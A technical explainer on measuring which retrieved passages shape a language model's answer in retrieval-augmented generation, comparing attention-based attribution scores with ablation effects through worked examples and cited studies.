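# How Closely Attention Scores Agree with Ablation Effects in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

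## Retrieved passages and the question of which ones shaped an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages of text and places them in a language model's prompt, next to the user's query, for the model to answer from. Because a model learns nothing new once its training ends, RAG has become the usual way to supply material that its training did not include, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, with a system that searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. They called what the model had learned in training parametric memory, to distinguish it from the retrieved text. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, survey systems in which the model decides whether to search,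 what to search for and when to stop, but putting the passages into the prompt remains the default way to supply them.

An invented example will serve for most of what follows. Someone asks in what year the Marlow Street library reopened after a flood, and the search returns four passages:

1. "The Marlow Street library closed in 2011, when the river flooded its ground floor."
2. "Repairs took two years, and the library reopened in 2013."
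3. "The town's other library, on Hill Road, dates from 1974."
4. "Hundreds of people queued on Marlow Street for the 2013 reopening."

The model answers: "The library reopened in 2013."

Passage 2 is the obvious candidate for the source of that answer, but passage 4 also contains the year, and the model may have learned the date in training and needed neither passage. The answer would read the same in every case. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) write in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that the field has no reliable way to verify whether retrieved text governs what a model writes.

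Context attribution is the task of scoring each source for its part in producing a given statement. A source is whatever unit receives the score, which is a passage in the library example but can also be a document, a sentence or a single token.

### The probability of an answer

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. After the four passages, the question and the words "The library reopened in", it might give "2013" a probability of 0.9 and "2011" 0.04, with the remaining 0.06 spread over thousands of other tokens. (Real models often split a year into two or more tokens, but this example treats it as one.) The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

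The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. If the five words of "The library reopened in 2013" have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.55. The product becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

This calculation works even if the model would not write the same answer again. One can feed it any prompt followed by any fixed answer and read off the probability of each answer token in a single run, or forward pass. One can therefore delete passage 2, keep the answer the same, and measure how probable the answer is now. Suppose the probability of the year falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the probabilities of the other four words don't change. The probability of the whole answer then falls from about 0.55 to about 0.18. An ablation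 effect is a change in the probability of the original answer when one or more sources are removed.

In the example, all of the fall comes from the year, because the question alone makes "The library reopened in" a likely opening. Lewis and colleagues observed a real case of this when their system generated a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. The system relied heavily on one document as it began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but that reliance faded after the title's first token. A comparable model without retrieval, given only the words "The Sun", completed the title from memory. A long sentence can therefore depend on a passage for only a token or two. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which formally defined context attribution, allows for this by letting the user select any stretch of the response and measuring the probability of that stretch alone, given everything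 before it.

### Layers and heads

The other kind of score comes from inside the model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the transformer as the standard design for large language models. A transformer represents each input token in its context as a long list of numbers, which is adjusted by a stack of layers. The adjustments come from attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, and the model converts the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

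A feed-forward block works on each token's list separately. An attention block brings in information from other tokens through several attention heads that work in parallel. When a head updates a token, it gives each token up to that point an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. If a head gives "2013" in passage 2 a weight of 0.6 when the model is about to write the year, more than half of the information it mixes in comes from that token.

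This arrangement gives strong reason to expect attention to be informative about sources. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations in RAG, points out that attention is the only mechanism that moves information between token positions. If passage 2 influenced the year in the answer, that influence passed through attention heads, whose weights can be inspected.

A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer produces 1,152 attention weights for every pair of output and input tokens, according to *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026). Heads also differ in what they pick out. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show this in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, using a report on an American football game. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, had written that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weight on exactly those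 three numbers in the report, while two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, put high weight on words with no apparent connection to the sentence. An attention score for a passage has to combine all these weights into one number, and there is more than one way to do that.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

Suppose now that the model gets the library question wrong and answers "The library reopened in 2011." It has taken the year from passage 1, which gives the date of the closure. In one sense the answer came from passage 1, since the model would not have written 2011 without it, but none of the four passages supports the answer.

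Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, gave the two senses the names now in use. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement by containing it word for word, paraphrasing it or logically implying it. This test compares only the source and the statement, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had produced it. Contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the model to write the statement, and its test is what the model would have done without the source. Worledge and colleagues were thinking mainly of training data, so they formally define it in terms of a model trained without a given document. In an appendix they extend the idea to text in the prompt, where the test is much easier to carry out, by leaving the passage out and running the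 model again.

In the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted the contributive sense for context attribution and justified the choice with a case like the misread passage. For the sentence about 2011, a corroborative method may return nothing, while a contributive method should return passage 1, which someone would need to trace the error.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a cited document supports an answer it did not shape. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved document containing that fact. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured something close to this more directly and found lower rates.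 They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false variant, asked the question again, and counted how often the model repeated the original fact, which could then only have come from memory. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims that came from memory. The mismatch therefore occurs in ordinary factual question answering, and a test of whether a passage supports an answer can fail completely as a test of whether it shaped the answer.

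Attention scores and ablation effects are both meant to measure contributive attribution, which concerns which passages shaped an answer. An ablation effect tests this directly by removing a passage and measuring how the answer changes. An attention score is computed from the model's attention weights during the run that produced the answer. Neither measures whether a passage supports what the answer says.

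Human evidence labels record a judgement about whether text supports an answer. In a small annotation exercise for *LAQuer* (2025), a study of how to trace selected parts of an output to their sources, annotators decided whether the attributed text supported each fact. HotpotQA, a widely used set of questions that each require information from two passages, has similar labels for supporting facts. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) observe in *AttriBoT* that much past work on attribution judged methods by how well they matched human annotations. Some papers add to the confusion by using "context attribution" itself in the corroborative sense. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) defines the task as finding the sentences that support an answer. A good match between attention and human labels is therefore evidence that attention identifies supporting text.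 In the case of the misread passage, a score that matched the labels perfectly would still miss the cause of the error.

Even within the contributive kind, Worledge and colleagues note that "what the model would have done without the source" can refer either to whether the exact original wording became less probable or to whether the model would now write something with a different meaning. In their example, about the diameter of the moon, losing a source might change the answer from "3,475 kilometers" to "3,475,000 meters", which changes the wording but not the fact. Ablation effects, as researchers normally compute them, measure the change in wording. They also measure the effect of a passage's text rather than the knowledge in it, a distinction Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) draw in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. If the model already knew when the library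 reopened, deleting passage 2 may change almost nothing, even though the passage is good evidence that bears directly on the question.

### Why compare the two scores

Ablation carries out the counterfactual directly, but attention is still useful, mainly because it takes less computation. Removing sources one at a time takes one run of the model for each source, plus one with everything in place, as Liu and colleagues set out. The four library passages need only five runs. But a reader checking a long document usually wants to know which sentence mattered. One of the ContextCite examples, an answer about the weather in Antarctica, has a context of 98 sentences, so attributing that single response would take 99 runs.

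Attention weights take almost no extra computation by comparison, because the model already computes them to write the answer. *Jevidence* (2026), which compares several attribution methods, counts no additional model evaluations for a method that reads recorded attention. Some fast implementations of attention never store the full set of weights, so one has to recompute the relevant ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry timed this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, and it took less than half as long as one forward pass. The ablation methods that performed about as well as theirs needed at least 32 passes for every answer.

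The objection that ablation takes too much computation is weaker than it used to be. ContextCite handles the 98 sentences in 32 runs by removing random groups of sentences and estimating each one's effect from the results. Liu and colleagues report speed-ups of more than 300 times over plain one-at-a-time removal. They reuse stored computations, discard whole unpromising paragraphs before looking at sentences, and use a small model in place of a large one. The last two steps are approximate, though, and a small model's ablation effects are evidence about the large model only to the extent that the two behave alike, whereas attention weights come from the same run that produced the answer.

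Attention scores take less compute than ablation, but they may not show which passages influenced an answer. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all, and in the football example two stray heads put weight on irrelevant text. Ablation provides a check. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry define tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. Anyone who accepts that definition can compute both scores for the same answers and see whether attention is a fair substitute for ablation.

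Are the retrieved passages with the highest attention scores also the ones whose removal most lowers the probability of the answer the model wrote, and does the match extend down the ranking or only to the top one or two? The result could well vary between models and with the method used to combine thousands of attention weights into a single score. It could also depend on the kind of answer, since copying a date from one passage is a different task from summarizing in new words, drawing a conclusion from two passages together, or recalling a fact the model knew before it saw any of them.

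## What an ablation effect measures

The simplest ablation effect comes from removing one source and leaving the rest alone. Call the answer R, the query Q, the full set of sources C and the source in question s. Liu and colleagues define the leave-one-out effect of s as a difference between two logarithms:

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

The first term is the log-probability of the answer given the full prompt. The second is the log-probability of the same answer given the prompt without s.

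In the library example, deleting passage 2 took the probability of the answer from about 0.55 to about 0.18. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the effect is log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. An effect of 0 means the deletion left the probability unchanged, and an effect of about 0.7 means it halved the probability. The four words whose probabilities stayed the same cancel out, so scoring the year alone (0.9 against 0.3) also gives 1.1. The effect is negative when deleting a passage raises the probability of the answer. Passage 1 contains a rival year, and if deleting it raised the probability of "2013" from 0.90 to 0.93, its effect would be about −0.03.

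Each of these numbers measures the effect of deleting one passage while the other three remain. Passage 4 also contains the year, so deleting passage 2 would probably have a larger effect if passage 4 were absent.

### Scores from random subsets

Instead of removing sources one at a time, Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate a score for every source at once, from runs that each delete about half of the context. Their method, ContextCite, works as follows:

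1. Toss a fair coin for each source, keeping it on heads and deleting it on tails. Repeat this to get, say, 32 random subsets of the context.
2. Put each subset in the prompt with the original query, and compute the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert each p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, and 0.3 has a logit of −0.85.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit as a constant plus one weight for each source present.
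5. Use the weights as the sources' scores.

The logit maps a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, onto the whole number line. This suits a linear model better because a sum of weights can be any number.

In step 4, ContextCite fits the weights using LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes the total size of the weights as well as the prediction error. A weight is nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most weights are exactly zero. The result is a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts how a removal would change the language model's probability.

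Suppose the surrogate for the year in the library answer has a constant of −1.7 and weights of −0.3, 3.0, 0 and 1.2 for passages 1 to 4. Four of its sixteen possible predictions are:

| Passages kept | Predicted logit | Predicted probability of "2013" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 1, 3, 4 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 1, 3 | −2.0 | 0.12 |

Because the surrogate is linear, passage 2 adds 3.0 to the logit whether or not passage 4 is present. Real answers sometimes behave this way. In the Antarctica example, two of the 98 sentences seemed to account for most of the answer. The probabilities from the random runs fell into four clusters, depending on which of those two sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Linearity is likely to fail when several sources repeat the same information, which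 a later section discusses.

ContextCite estimated weights for those 98 sentences from only 32 runs. Counting the constant, the surrogate has 99 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the 32 results perfectly. ContextCite deals with this by assuming that most of the weights are zero. A coin toss decides whether each sentence is present in each run, so the chance that two given sentences have the same record of presence and absence over all 32 runs is about one in four billion. If the answer's probability rises and falls with one sentence's presence, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. A sentence with a weak effect is much harder to identify this way.

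Cohen-Wang and colleagues support this with a known theorem about sparse regression. The number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. Going from 98 sentences to 196 raises k log d by only about 15%, whereas doubling the number of sentences that matter doubles it.

The researchers also checked that k tends to be small. They had Llama-3-8B summarize news articles and answer Google queries from Wikipedia pages, with 1,000 examples of each task. They then deleted each sentence in turn and counted those whose removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. Few sentences had an effect that large, even in long contexts. The surrogate predicted the effects of removal less well when the researchers treated each word as a source, perhaps because a statement can depend on many words at once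 and words depend on one another more than sentences do.

A surrogate weight and a leave-one-out effect also measure what a sentence adds to different contexts. A typical ContextCite run on the Antarctica page includes about 49 sentences, so a weight estimates what a sentence adds, on average, when half the context is missing. A leave-one-out effect measures what it adds to the full context the model answered from. Passage 4 might score low on leave-one-out, because passage 2 always supplies the year, and higher in ContextCite, where passage 2 is missing from half of the runs.

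### The cost in model runs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The ablations are independent, so they can all run in parallel. The same runs can be used to score any sentence in the response, so each additional sentence requires only another regression.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of runs needed to estimate leave-one-out effects to a given accuracy need not grow with the number of sources. ContextCite has no comparable guarantee. Their method allows sources to be partly removed, and it measures how the answer's log-probability responds when the degree of removal changes slightly for many sources at once. The proof requires a property they call stability, which means that the terms describing curvature and interactions between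 sources shrink quickly as they become more complex.

Liaw and colleagues gave a small Llama model 12 short news items, one of which reported a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated, and asked about the color. Removing that item lowered the probability of the original answer more than removing any other. With the item held in place, the more complex terms did shrink over the four levels they measured. But they call the experiment extremely minimal and note that with 12 items it may be faster to remove each one. Each of their runs also takes more computation than an ordinary one because it has to compute derivatives, so for now the saving is mainly theoretical.

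### Deleting, masking and replacing

Researchers use the word "ablation" for at least three interventions, which leave different things in place.

ContextCite deletes the ablated sentences, joins the remaining ones, and gives the model the shorter text. If passage 2 is 12 tokens long, deleting it moves everything after it up by 12 places, so passage 1 ends up 12 tokens closer to the question. Nothing in the prompt indicates that a passage is missing.

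Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry mask text instead of deleting it. Their method, AT2, learns from ablations how to turn attention weights into scores. In those ablations, the ablated text stays in the prompt, but an attention mask prevents every head in every layer from giving its tokens any weight. Liaw and colleagues show that this is equivalent to deleting the tokens while keeping all the others at their original positions. If passage 2 is masked, none of its information can reach other tokens, so the rest of the computation proceeds as if the passage were absent. The only difference from ContextCite's deletion is that passage 1 stays as far from the question as it was.

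The equivalence no longer holds when the mask covers less. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) masks a stretch of text only at the point where the model writes the target token. By then the model has already processed the later text with that stretch in view, so information from it can still affect the answer. The paper acknowledges this and treats its result as an approximation to removal. Masking only a few heads leaves even more ways for the text to affect the output. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), blocking eight copying heads from attending to a prefix of mixed useful and irrelevant text lowered the correct token's raw score by at most 0.145 across five models. A small effect like this shows how much the output depends on the blocked connections, but the text may still matter a great deal through other connections.

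Replacement keeps a token's position in the prompt but puts a different token there. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces the source tokens with copies of the end-of-text token and leaves every other prompt token unchanged. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a special mask token. The rationale is that this removes the word's meaning without changing the rest of the sentence or giving the model unfamiliar input.

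Replacing a word with a placeholder probably doesn't isolate the word's effect, because the model's output also depends on how it processes the placeholder. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe a hypothetical classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If a mask token replaces the word, the output depends on how the classifier responds to a token that never appeared in that training. The word's measured effect then depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the model's random initialization.

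Hase and colleagues also tested how much the choice of intervention matters. They randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from short texts and measured how accurately BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained as classifiers, could still label them. Accuracy fell least when they masked attention to the tokens or replaced them with mask tokens. On a set of movie-review sentences, deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 percentage points more than masking the same tokens. *SyntaxShap* (2024) reports a smaller difference with generative models. Removing attention from tokens and replacing them with random ones gave similar results on Mistral 7B, while on GPT-2 random replacement made the explanations slightly less faithful. The explanation methods tested ranked the same either way.

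Neither experiment removed whole passages from a RAG prompt. Removing a whole passage keeps the remaining sentences intact, unlike deleting scattered words, which breaks sentences and may explain some of RoBERTa's errors. The difference between ContextCite's deletion and AT2's masking is therefore probably smaller than the classifier results suggest, though position could still matter in a long prompt.

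### Side effects of removal

Even a clean deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that says John lives in Boston and Charlie lives in New York, then continues, "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. If the model had answered that Charlie visits San Francisco, the deletion would make that answer less probable, even though the deleted sentence doesn't mention San Francisco.

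Part of this effect is properly attributed to the sentence about Charlie, because it established who "He" was. But deleting it also created a false statement about John, and the measured effect includes the model's response to that statement. Masking the sentence in every layer has the same problem. Masking it only where the model writes the answer might avoid this, since the model may already have connected "He" with Charlie by then. That connection would be a trace of the masked sentence, and such traces also make this mask a poor substitute for removal.

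The library passages have a milder version of the problem. Passage 2 refers only to "the library", and passage 1 identifies which one. Deleting passage 1 therefore removes a competing year and also makes passage 2 vaguer, so the leave-one-out effect of passage 1 combines both changes. Larger sources reduce this risk because a pronoun and the name it refers to are more often in the same source.

Another limitation is that the leave-one-out effect is computed on a fixed answer, so it doesn't measure what the model would have written without the passage. Suppose again that deleting passage 2 lowers the probability of "2013" from 0.9 to 0.3. The leave-one-out effect is 1.1 wherever the lost probability goes. If "2011" rises to 0.6, the model would probably now give the wrong year. If the other 0.7 is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, "2013" is still the most likely choice and the answer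 may not change.

Some researchers therefore have the model answer again. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) removes part of the input, such as a hint that the answer is B, and records whether the answer changes and what the new one is. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) removes the top-scoring passages and measures how much the meaning of the new response differs from the original. Unlike ContextCite, which needs the model's probabilities, comparing texts works with commercial models that do not reveal them. However, it is less sensitive. If a passage raises the probability of the year from 0.6 to 0.9, removing it may still leave the text unchanged.

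Abbas and colleagues object more fundamentally that deleting a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer at once, without forcing a choice between them. Their own test replaces a value in the passages with a false one and checks which of the two the answer gives, although they had to discard the 19% to 24% of answers that gave neither. They conclude that deletion measures how much a passage contributes to the probability of a claim, not whether the claim originated there. These two things differ most clearly for facts the model learned in training. Deletion works on any text, however, while their test needs a number that appears in both the passages and the answer. Only 16.5% of the long explanatory answers in one of their datasets contained such a number.

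Removing text also makes the context shorter and less cluttered, which can shift probabilities whatever the text contained. *The Intrusion Pathway* examines how context that holds no evidence can degrade a model's performance. Consistent with this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the model's answers to two sets of questions improved when it answered again with only the highest-scoring sentences. Removing an irrelevant passage may therefore make a correct answer more probable, giving the passage a negative effect because it was a distraction. This matters little when only one sentence out of 98 is removed. ContextCite removes about half of the sentences each time, but a shift common to all the halved contexts is absorbed mainly by the surrogate's constant, which does not affect the ranking of the sources.

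Hase and colleagues discuss a concern from earlier work that when ablation lowers a model's confidence, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or an input unlike anything in the model's training. They reply that for one particular trained model there is no such ambiguity, since the change to the input did change the output. They are concerned instead that people expect the score to reflect what the model has learned about the text. To address this, they included ablated inputs in the training, which made their classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on such inputs. But retraining a language model this way means explaining a different model. The concern matters less for RAG, where a prompt with three passages is as normal as one with four.

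Despite all this, ablation has the advantage of testing a source's influence by removing it. Liu and colleagues call this perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance. A leave-one-out effect also involves no estimation, because it is the exact change in log-probability that the removal produced. The only doubt is how to interpret that change.

A surrogate's scores are estimates and can be wrong even about the effects of deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few random ablations from the fit and comparing the surrogate's predictions for them with what the model does. With 40 runs, for example, one could fit the surrogate on 32 and test it on the other eight. If it predicts those eight poorly, the scores for that answer deserve little trust, perhaps because the sources do not combine linearly. This test cannot detect the problem with "He", because the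 held-back runs delete sentences in the same way as the rest.

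## What an attention score measures

An attention score is calculated from the weights that each attention head computes while the model writes the answer. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gives the formula for those weights.

To update a token, a head multiplies the tokens' lists of numbers by matrices that the model learned in training. This gives the token a query vector, q. It also gives that token and every earlier one a key vector, k, and a value vector, v. For each token j, the head then computes

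weight on j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_m / √d)

Here q · k_j is the dot product of the query with token j's key, which is large when the two match well. The number d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by √d offsets the tendency of longer vectors to have larger dot products. The sum Σ runs over every token m up to that point, so the weights add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

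output = Σ (weight on j) × v_j

Suppose the model has written "The library reopened in", and an attention head attends to only three tokens: "2013" in passage 2, "2013" in passage 4 and "2011" in passage 1. If the scaled dot products are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which normalize to weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In an attention head, the queries and keys determine the weight given to each token, and the values determine what information each token contributes. Most attention scores use the weights but not the values.

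### From weights to a passage's score

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry turn the weights into a score for a source in four steps:

1. For one head and one answer token, add up the weights on all the source's tokens.
2. Average these totals over the answer's tokens.
3. Do the same for every head in every layer, which gives the source one number per head.
4. Combine those numbers into a single score.

Averaged attention takes the plain mean in step 4, so all heads and layers count equally. The version in the ContextCite paper sums the weights over the answer's tokens in step 2 instead of averaging them. This multiplies every source's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change.

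Because step 2 averages over the selected words, an attention score depends on how much of the answer one selects. Suppose the answer has five words, one of which is a year. A head gives passage 2 a total weight of 0.6 when the model is about to write the year and 0.1 for each of the other four words, so passage 2 averages 0.2. The same head gives passage 1 a weight of 0.1 for the year and 0.3 for each of the other words, so passage 1 scores higher, with an average of 0.26. If one selects only the year, passage 2 scores higher, with 0.6 against 0.1 for passage 1. The leave-one-out effect of passage 2, by contrast, was 1.1 for both the full answer and the year alone.

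Step 4 can hide a single informative head in the same way. In a model with 1,152 heads, suppose one head gives passage 2 a weight of 0.6 and all the others give it 0.01. Passage 2's average is then about 0.0105. A passage that gets 0 from the first head and 0.011 from each of the others averages about 0.0110 and ranks higher, because a difference of 0.001 across 1,151 heads outweighs the one head that located the year. A later section covers methods that learn how much each head should count.

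Attention in different layers may also relate to different output words. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined a German-to-English translation system in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. When the system had just written "a" and was about to write "student", heads in the earlier layers put large weights on "ein" ("a"), while heads in the later layers put them on "Schüler" ("student"). If language models behave similarly, averaged attention for the year in the library answer mixes weights that relate to "2013" with weights that relate to the preceding word, "in".

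### Why a large weight can go with a small effect

Leaving out the values has a consequence that a little algebra makes exact. Suppose a head gives the tokens of source S a total weight of a, which leaves 1 − a for all the other tokens. Let V_S be the mean value vector of S's tokens, counting each token in proportion to its weight, and let V_R be the same mean for the rest. The head's output is then

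a × V_S + (1 − a) × V_R

Now remove S. Its terms disappear from the sum in the weight formula, so all the remaining weights grow by the same factor and again add up to 1. (In the three-token example, removing the year in passage 2 turns the other two weights from 0.24 and 0.09 into 0.73 and 0.27.) The head's output becomes V_R. Subtracting the new output from the old one gives the change:

a × (V_S − V_R)

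The effect of removing S on a head's output depends on both the attention weight on S and the difference between what the head reads from S and what it would read without S.

An example with two heads, where each value vector is a single number, shows how this can reverse a ranking. The first head gives passage 2 a weight of 0.6 and passage 4 no weight. Its mean value is 1.0 for passage 2 and 0.9 for the rest, so removing passage 2 changes its output by 0.06, from 0.96 to 0.90. The second head gives passage 4 a weight of 0.1 and passage 2 no weight. Its mean value is 5 for passage 4 and 0 for the rest, so removing passage 4 changes its output by 0.5, from 0.5 to 0. Averaged over the two heads, passage 2 gets six times as much attention as passage 4 (0.30 versus 0.05), but removing passage 4 changes the heads' combined output about eight times as much as removing passage 2.

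Attention scores and ablation effects can also differ in sign. Attention weights are never negative, whereas V_S − V_R can push the output in either direction. In the earlier example, deleting passage 1 slightly raised the probability of "2013", so the passage's effect was −0.03. A head that compares the two years may well give passage 1 a sizeable weight, but the attention score would not show that the passage lowered the probability of the answer.

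The derivation covers one head in one layer and assumes that the queries, keys and values of the remaining tokens stay the same. If one masks a passage in every layer, this assumption holds in the first layer, where these vectors depend only on the tokens and their positions. It fails in later layers because the remaining tokens have already passed through a layer without the passage. Deleting the text instead of masking it also changes the positions of the tokens after it. The algebra therefore proves that the two rankings can disagree, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

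Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a score that also accounts for the value vectors. They multiply each token's value vector by its attention weight and use the length, or norm, of the result as the token's score. Their value vector includes the head's final matrix multiplication. To combine the heads in a layer, they add the weighted vectors before taking the norm, so contributions in opposite directions cancel.

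In BERT, the norms differed from the weights. Heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but its value vectors were so short that it contributed little. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no smaller. In the translation system, Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring German word was the one human annotators had matched to the English word. Using norms instead of weights lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer, and from 68.5% to 60.4% on average across all layers. The choice of layer therefore mattered far more than the switch from weights to norms.

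Using norms solves only part of the problem shown in the derivation. In the two-head example, passage 2 scores 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 and passage 4 scores 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The gap is smaller, but passage 2 still ranks first because a norm measures the size of a source's contribution, not how much that contribution differs from what would replace it. Norms are also never negative.

### Information that passes through other tokens

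The question about the library comes after the passages in the prompt, so heads that update the question's tokens can also read from the passages. Suppose an early layer copies the year from passage 2 into the representation of the word "reopened" in the question. When the model is about to write the year, a later head can get it from "reopened" without giving passage 2 any weight. Averaged attention would count that weight toward the question, which is not a source, even though the model would still lose the year if passage 2 were removed. Information can also mix between passages. Passage 4 comes after passage 2, so a large weight on passage 4's tokens may partly reflect information copied from passage 2.

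Attention rollout is an attempt to follow these indirect routes. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) average the attention weights of all the heads in each layer. Because a layer adds its heads' output to what a token already holds, they halve the averaged weights and assign the remaining half of the weight to the token itself. They then multiply the weights along each route from a source to the answer and add up the products, which is the same as multiplying the layers' attention matrices together.

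Take a model with two layers, and treat passage 2 as a single token. Suppose the averaged weights are as follows:

| Layer | Position | Weight on passage 2 | Weight on "reopened" in the question | Weight on the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "reopened" | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| 1 | Answer position | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Answer position | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The answer position gives passage 2 a weight of 0.1 in both layers, so its averaged attention is 0.1. In the rollout, the answer position's second-layer weights become 0.05 on passage 2, 0.3 on "reopened" and 0.65 on itself. The route through "reopened" contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Direct attention to passage 2 contributes 0.05 in the second layer and 0.65 × 0.05, or about 0.03, in the first. The total is 0.17, and more than half of it comes through "reopened", which is part of the question.

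Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with a form of ablation. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's attention weights and 0.71 with rollout through all six layers. The correlation with the first layer's plain weights was 0.69, probably because each position in that layer still holds information only about its own word.

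That is a good result for rollout, but the model was very small and one noun usually decides the answer in the task. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector, in a larger model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The correlation was 0.09 for the final layer's weights and 0.13 for rollout. They also warn that, unless corrected, rollout favors the start of the prompt in models where tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in the language models that RAG systems use.

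Rollout also ignores the value vectors, and it skips the feed-forward blocks. It treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that moves between two tokens. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as describing how information could spread through the attention weights, not how the tokens' internal representations actually change.

Neither method accounts for what later layers do with a head's output. A head might add the year from passage 2 to the answer position without later layers using it. Later layers may also transform the output, so that the same change in it raises the probability of "2013" in one context and lowers it in another. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier reports that removing some heads from a transformer leaves its performance unchanged or even improves it. A passage could receive most of such a head's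 attention without affecting the answer.

### Attention before the choice of a word

The model computes its attention weights before the system picks the next token. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". It would probably attend to text relevant to both words, although only one will appear in the answer.

In the library example, the model gave "2013" a probability of 0.9 and "2011" a probability of 0.04. A system that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would occasionally write "2011". The attention weights at that step would be the same whichever year it wrote, and so would any score for the year based on them. The ablation effects would differ, because removing passage 1 makes "2013" slightly more probable but would very likely make "2011" less probable, since no other passage contains that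 year.

Because attention contributes to the model's whole distribution over next tokens, its weights are hardest to tie to the chosen token when the model is undecided. If one token has nearly all the probability, the attention mostly contributes to that token. In a longer answer, the weights at later steps also reflect the earlier choices, since those words are now part of the text. Rollout scores aren't specific to the chosen output either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that when rollout is applied to an image classifier, it scores each part of the image regardless of which class scores highest.

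### The dispute of 2019

Researchers had used attention weights as explanations for years before anyone tested them systematically. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reports experiments mainly on BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks were classifying texts, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

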